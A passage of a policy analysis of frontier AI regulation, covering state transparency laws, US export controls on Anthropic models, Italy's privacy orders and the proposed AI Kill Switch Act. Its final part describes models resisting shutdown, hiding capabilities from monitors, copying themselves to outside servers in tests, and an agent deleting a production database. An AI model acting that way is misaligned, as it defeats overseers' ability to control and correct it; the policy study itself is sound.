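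California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't let the office demand test results, inspect the model or order the company to stop using it. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty only if a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that has done none of these things faces no penalty under SB 53, even if its model is dangerous.

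In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, lets the office make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. The office can't order changes to a model. In Illinois, developers report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so the Attorney General, who can sue, doesn't have to wait for the agency to pass the report on.

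None of the laws creates a general power to demand documents, such as the European Commission has. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. An attorney general who suspected a breach could probably subpoena that information under general investigative powers.

The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so officials may never receive a report of some dangerous events. If a criminal group copied a frontier model, for example, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt.

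New York and Illinois also require registration from January 2027. Large developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the administrative costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and neither law provides for refusing it on safety grounds. The agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing.

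| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Order to change or stop a model | None | None | None |
| Injunction against a model's release or use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
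| Highest penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Penalty that an agency can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

### New York's ban on risky releases

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which it sent to the governor in June 2025. The bill required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and barred deployment that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model acting, without meaningful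 human intervention, in a way that would be a crime.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no one had been hurt. If a developer had released a model that its own tests showed could help build a biological weapon, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop the release, but the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The bill also gave the Attorney General access to the developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires.

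Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the bill to be closer to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that took much of its text from California but kept several provisions from the original. Hochul signed the original bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. She signed it on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

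The amendment replaced the original article, removing the ban on risky releases, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the provision for injunctions. The new law requires a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer therefore decides whether the risk is acceptable, whereas the June bill would have let the Attorney General take that question to court.

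Legislators also cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

The ban may have been in force briefly. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days later, the amendment postponed the whole act to January 1, 2027. There is no sign that anyone relied on the ban.

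### How a published framework can restrain a developer

The strongest provision left in all three laws requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it manages the risks of internal use. Suppose a company's framework promises that if a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help, the company will pause its release until outside testers have approved the safeguards. If a model reaches that threshold and the company releases it without that approval because a competitor is about to launch, the company breaches this duty.

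The company has then failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty without showing that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous. The state needs to prove only what the company promised and what it did. If the company also claimed to have followed its framework, that false statement would be a second violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

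A framework can also restrain a developer before release. If a developer promises to stop training when a test shows a certain capability, continuing to train is a breach that can bring a penalty. Neither the European Commission nor California under SB 53 has the power to stop a training run. The laws require developers to describe their approach, but none requires such a promise, and a developer that writes only that it will "consider appropriate measures" has committed to almost nothing.

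The penalty for breaking the promise is up to $1 million in California and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. Illinois would add up to $1 million more from 2028, when its framework duty begins. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and one just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes it in within 18 hours. If a company would lose a large customer by delaying a launch, paying the penalty would be cheaper.

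The statutes don't define a single violation, so an attorney general might argue that each day of a forbidden release counts separately. Thirty days would then cost up to $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. The company would reply that one release is one violation. A court could accept either argument, but New York and Illinois expressly set a $1,000 daily penalty for registration failures, which seems to weaken the case for a daily count where the statutes don't mention one.

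A company can also change the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need officials' approval, and the justification only has to explain the change. Read literally, the 30-day rule would let a company drop its promise, release the model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. An attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, and that reading better fits the duty to publish the framework. But a company that published the change before releasing the model would probably not be in breach.

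This makes the framework a weak restraint on a determined company. It probably works better inside companies, where a safety team can tell executives that an unpublished exception would be illegal and that a published one would need a public explanation. SB 53 and SB 315 also protect staff responsible for critical safety risks who report violations. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the RAISE Act has no such protection.

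### Whether a court could enforce the promise

SB 53 provides for injunctions only in its whistleblower chapter. If a developer fired a safety engineer for reporting a violation, a judge could order temporary relief on reasonable cause, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order. The Act does not let the judge pause the model the engineer warned about.

But all three laws preserve remedies under existing law, so an attorney general would probably seek an injunction under existing law. In California, the obvious choice is the Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to prohibit any unlawful business practice. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that this law makes violations of other statutes independently actionable. A developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, so the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the promises in it, including a promise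 to pause.

New York's Attorney General has a similar power under Executive Law section 63(12) and can seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business on five days' notice. A single release might qualify as repeated, because the statute's definition includes conduct that affects more than one person. In February 2026 the state broadened the Attorney General's consumer-protection powers to cover unfair and abusive practices, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026). In Illinois, an attorney general could argue that a developer deceives customers by publishing a safety promise and then breaking it. The state's consumer fraud law lets courts prohibit such deception.

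In New York, developers would have a good argument that legislators didn't want courts to stop models under this law. Legislators passed a bill that provided for injunctions, then deleted that provision and kept only penalties. The Attorney General would answer that section 63(12) already existed and that the final text expressly preserves existing remedies. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

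Private parties can do even less to enforce these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California reserves only the civil penalty for its Attorney General. Someone who lost money because of a breach might therefore try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

Even if a judge granted an injunction ordering the developer to comply with its framework, the developer could amend the framework, publish a justification and ask the judge to lift the injunction. These routes also don't help much unless the developer has broken some law. The Attorney General can't use SB 53 to stop a release that the developer's framework allows, even if independent experts think the release is reckless.

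### What the new audit laws add

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, so that officials can find out when a developer breaks its promises and penalise it. Neither California nor New York requires this. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports any material deviations from the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety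 Measures Act*, officials can request access to the report, but it may still be redacted.

A developer that skips the audit risks the same penalties as one that violates its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The auditor can't delay a release or require a repair, and doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe. A company with a permissive framework could therefore release a dangerous model and still receive a clean report. Because audits are annual, a breach in February might not be discovered until the following year.

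California created a voluntary audit system on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, since a good report could help show that they had been careful.

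AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive (2026). Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 gives California the power to order a developer to do anything to a model. Under SB 813, the agency can only suspend or end an auditor's designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or weak cybersecurity.

The two laws may still help Illinois find auditors. Its first audits are due the year after California must have its criteria ready, and few auditors have experience with frontier models. A firm that California designates could presumably audit for Illinois too, if it met the Illinois rules. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has also told officials to study such a system.

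### The case for disclosure without orders

California's legislators explained in the findings of SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but did not all report enough, and that the government needed timely and accurate information about models only their developers could examine. On this view, disclosure comes before orders because a state needs to know what developers are finding in their tests to decide sensibly when to stop a model.

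States also have less expertise than the companies that would receive their orders, and a mistaken order could interrupt a service used nationwide. A framework avoids some of this difficulty because the developer's specialists choose the tests and safeguards and can change them as models improve.

Disclosure is also easier to enact. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing California's SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Governor JB Pritzker argued states had to act because Congress and the president were unwilling to. Developers may also find it easier to follow similar laws in several states than three different systems of orders. The companies' support also suggests that the law is weak, since they had little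 to fear from a $1 million penalty.

### The case against it

In a statement published by the New York State Senate in June 2025, Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, compared AI without basic safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison suited the bill at that time, which required appropriate safeguards and banned unreasonable risks. The final law instead requires developers to describe their safeguards and follow that description, which leaves the choice of safeguards to them.

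The public won't see the most important information, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states and the yearly summaries are anonymous. There is good reason for this, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But supporters of disclosure expect customers, investors and journalists to put pressure on careless companies, and these groups won't know which company to criticise. The officials who read the reports have little power to act on them.

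Limited expertise is a convincing reason not to let a state attorney general shut down any model that looks dangerous. It is a much weaker reason to rule out injunctions that enforce a developer's own framework, because a judge would only need to compare a written promise with what the company did, as courts routinely do in contract cases. The deleted New York provision would have allowed such injunctions without creating a new agency. Legislators could also have required developers to publish changes to their frameworks before acting on them.

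Each law requires reviews that could reopen the question. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, but only to SB 53's definitions of covered models and developers. New York's office must include any changes it recommends to any part of the law in its annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same by January 2029.

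## Restrictions already imposed under older laws

Governments have already used older laws to restrict leading AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide the same evening. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. All three were administrative orders that took effect immediately, without a judge.

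### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for use in defending computer systems. US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

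Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. They bind the company at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the government doesn't publish them.

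Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). US citizens and permanent residents did not count as foreign persons, but some of Anthropic's employees did.

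Lutnick didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off, so in principle the company could have kept serving Americans. But it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time and, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), had only about 90 minutes to comply. It therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. The letter didn't require Anthropic to stop training or prevent its American staff from using the models internally.

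Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws on frontier models include comparable penalties for executives.

### The finding and the evidence

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The 2018 Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The formal finding therefore concerned who might obtain the models. Neither ground required Commerce to show that the models were unsafe for the public.

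The immediate cause, however, was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration issued the letter only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

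Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

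Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no technical evidence against it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He referred questions about the analysis to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be accurate, because safeguards can be strong by industry standards and still leave a risk that officials won't accept. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here without seeing the evaluation.

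Other important facts are missing. On June 18, two House members from each party asked Lutnick which tests supported the finding, who had carried them out and whether other models had the same ability. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what Anthropic would have to do to have the controls lifted. Commerce had published neither criteria nor its own letter, although Bloomberg published that letter on June 16.

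### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

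On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, but most customers waited until the nineteenth day for access. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic committed to looking for security risks and fixing them, working with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the precise terms have not been disclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Spencer Fane also notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing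 them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

No court ruled on the restriction, and Anthropic had no formal hearing before it took effect. The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company whose programmers include Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to set the directive aside. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026).

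Anthropic didn't join the suit. It probably expected negotiation to be faster, and US law gives companies little help in challenging export controls. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies in court. A plaintiff can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that the agency reasoned badly. A company can also appeal to the BIS Under Secretary, but an appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless he agrees, and in this case his superior had signed the letter.

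### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Commerce's legal position is weakest on whether a customer who uses a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, but Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and its customers never received the weights.

BIS had previously treated this kind of access as outside its control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

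Commerce could argue that access can amount to a transfer in practice through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing. Export rules treat the release of source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export but exclude object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that risk does not make releasing object code an export, the risk of distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a chatbot as one.

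Another theory is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a hacking tool that already needs an export licence, the explanation could count as an export. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models and did not identify any dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that he did not identify the controlled items the answers might help someone build.

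The military intelligence regulation has a narrower purpose than the order. It deals with named countries, whereas the letter cut off Canadian programmers and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. To defend a worldwide ban, Commerce would have to argue that nobody abroad could safely have access while the filters were unreliable. That argument depends on evidence Commerce hasn't published.

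Commerce may also have skipped a required step. The House members asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter did not require interagency review. His position has some support in the Act, which mentions such letters as a form of interim control, but only for technologies that officials have already identified through the interagency process. A court could reasonably have ruled against Commerce on this point or on remote access, though judges are usually reluctant to overrule national security decisions while the alleged danger continues.

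### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Chatbots process personal data whenever users type something about themselves, so a company can rarely obey such an order without closing the service in that country.

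On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On March 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also criticised OpenAI for not telling people about its use of their data, for having no legal basis for collecting it on a large scale to train models, for ChatGPT's false statements about people, and for not checking users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

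OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On April 11, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice and choose a valid legal basis for training on personal data. It also had to add an age check for new users and let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It had until the end of September to add a stronger age-verification system. OpenAI made the main changes and reopened ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, about four weeks after the block.

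OpenAI knew what it had to do to return to Italy and by when, while Anthropic's customers and the House members could not find out the same about Fable 5. But none of the conditions on OpenAI concerned what the model could do. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy throughout.

The block was also easy to evade. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with others in Europe. They estimated that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose.

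In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine for the underlying violations. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the 2023 order had long ended and OpenAI had changed its service to comply with it. A court victory three years later is of little help to a developer that has already complied with an urgent order so that it could return to the market.

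The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, but its order had less effect. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30, the Garante found this answer wholly unsatisfactory and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website and installed copies reportedly kept working for many users. OpenAI had complied within a day because it wanted its Italian customers back, whereas DeepSeek had no EU office and little to lose in Italy. No court is known to have ruled on the order.

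The Garante could act alone in both cases partly because neither company had an establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since opened an Irish company, so Ireland's data protection authority now leads on its case. When a company has a lead authority, the GDPR usually lets other national authorities act on their own only in exceptional, urgent cases, and for no more than three months.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
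|---|---|---|---|
| Formal ground | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Unlawful handling of personal data | Unlawful handling of personal data |
| Time to the order | 3 days after release | 10 days after the data leak | 2 days after the first questions |
| Area affected | Worldwide, because the developer couldn't sort its users | Italy | Italy |
| Published conditions for lifting | None | Yes | None known |
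| Compliance | Same day | Next day | Partial |

### What these laws are good for

The best argument for using older laws is that they were available. In June 2026, no US statute on AI let a federal official stop a dangerous model, and the European Commission's powers would not take effect for another seven weeks. A voluntary arrangement may also work better when backed by the threat of enforcement. An executive order of June 2 had invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concedes that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools, although it considers the use of export law against Anthropic a mistake.

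The threat seems to have worked on other developers too. In June, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat has made the voluntary framework coercive in practice, even though the executive order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Export controls let officials act quickly, but also without having to explain themselves. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. This matters particularly in Anthropic's case because the company was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did so after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Nobody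 has shown that this dispute caused the export controls, but the government can't easily show that it didn't, because it has published no standard and there is no sign of similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress should set standards if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

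Neither law is well suited to the dangers that worry people most about frontier models. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed Lutnick's letter and kept Fable 5 online for every American, including criminals who knew the Amazon technique. Similarly, the Garante would have no ground to stop a developer with perfect privacy practices from offering Italians a model that helps design pathogens. Both laws can also restrict harmless models, because they apply regardless of a model's abilities.

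Export controls also cover some stages of a model's life better than others. They are a good tool against the transfer or sale of a dangerous model abroad, because they could prevent a developer from sending its weights to a foreign company. They could also keep foreign engineers away from a model in training, which would slow many American laboratories but couldn't stop the training run. They may not cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, because the regulations generally exclude published software. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI and that domestic regulation would work better.

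Privacy law can apply to AI training if the data include personal information. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection authority went to court, X agreed to suspend its use of some European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok. A developer could respond to such a restriction by removing the data and continuing the training run.

BIS could make its approach less arbitrary by publishing a control that defines which technical abilities require a licence, as Mayer Brown suggests. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute over hosted models if the Senate also passed it. Even with both changes, Commerce could restrict a model only because of who might use it abroad or which foreign nationals might use it in the United States.

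## The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23, 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model, so officials would no longer have to stretch export law. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) called the order against Anthropic "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies".

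The bill combines this power with a requirement that companies be able to shut down their models, whereas California's SB 1047 included only that requirement.

### Who the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate a covered AI system or a product that contains one. It must offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

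The state laws also set a $500 million threshold, but they count a company's whole revenue. Revenue from one technology is harder to measure, since a company that builds a model into its office software may not charge for it separately. New models are a bigger problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model had to meet the revenue test by itself, the Secretary could not have issued an order about Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest. A court would probably avoid that result by adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered systems, but the bill's wording is unclear.

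The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects computer networks. CISA would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies advancing AI with national-security uses, and how companies make model weights available. The bill doesn't limit how far CISA could move the two financial thresholds.

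A company can be covered without having trained the model. A cloud provider that resells another company's model, or a software firm whose coding assistant uses such a model, could meet all three conditions. The Secretary could then order the cloud provider to stop running the model, which would help if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its own systems.

The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that only publishes weights probably falls outside the bill too, because it doesn't run the model for anyone. If the developer also sells access through an API, the Secretary could order it to close the API, but copies on other people's computers would keep working.

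### The duty to have an off switch

Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules that require each covered company to be able to do the following:

- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risking a covered incident, or as risking a breach of the law or of the company's terms of service
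- shut the model down

The rules would also require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

CISA would also have to consider requiring finer controls for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. A company might have to be able to slow the model's responses, cut the computing power available to it, disable a capability such as web browsing, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. The last of these matters to a hospital or power company that depends on the model. The final rules could leave these controls out, because CISA would only have to consider them. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

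The basic duty is easy to meet for a hosted model. Anthropic switched two models off worldwide in an evening without any such law. The duty would be harder to meet for a company whose customers run copies on their own servers, because the company would need some technical or contractual way of stopping those copies. It would be hardest to meet where a model resists shutdown, for instance by copying itself to another machine. The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches or hold drills, although CISA could add this by rule. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, so companies might have to build their switches three months before the standards came out.

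### What has to happen before an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must have happened outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a covered model down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
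- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, getting access to its own weights without permission, and disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context".

Only the second kind requires any harm, and the last is very broad. Lieu described an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and later explained the deletion as an attempt to fix a credential problem. If the underlying model were large enough, that episode could count as a loss of control, even though nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $100 million. Such incidents will probably be common as companies give agents more work. The main limit on the Secretary would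 then be the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because it doesn't cover a very dangerous model before an incident occurs. If a developer's tests showed that a chatbot already on sale could help a novice design a pathogen, the Secretary could not act, because the chatbot would have done what its users wanted, hidden nothing and killed nobody. If a terrorist group then used it and ten people died, the Secretary could act on the ground that the developer never intended the deaths, though the company might object that the group, as the operator, had intended them.

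Supporters tend to describe a wider power than the bill contains. Lieu wrote that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, referred to a "credible risk of catastrophic harm" in a statement that Lieu's office published. The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on the finer controls that CISA must consider, not in the power to issue orders.

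The Anthropic episode would probably not have given the Secretary a covered incident to act on, although the same press release presents the bill as an answer to that episode and to future cases of "insufficient guardrails". Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by probing the model, which may well count as structured testing, and the model was following its users' instructions when it wrote the code. Commerce's letter would probably still have been the quickest tool.

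The exception for testing also excludes some of the evidence that supporters cite. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, backed the bill by pointing to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers, but such results could not justify an order. The exception is reasonable because developers provoke bad behaviour in order to fix it, and they would look less hard if every discovery could lead to a shutdown. But the bill could have let test results support milder orders, such as a limit on one capability. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident like the July breach of Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

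### What the Secretary could order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The order could include any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out.

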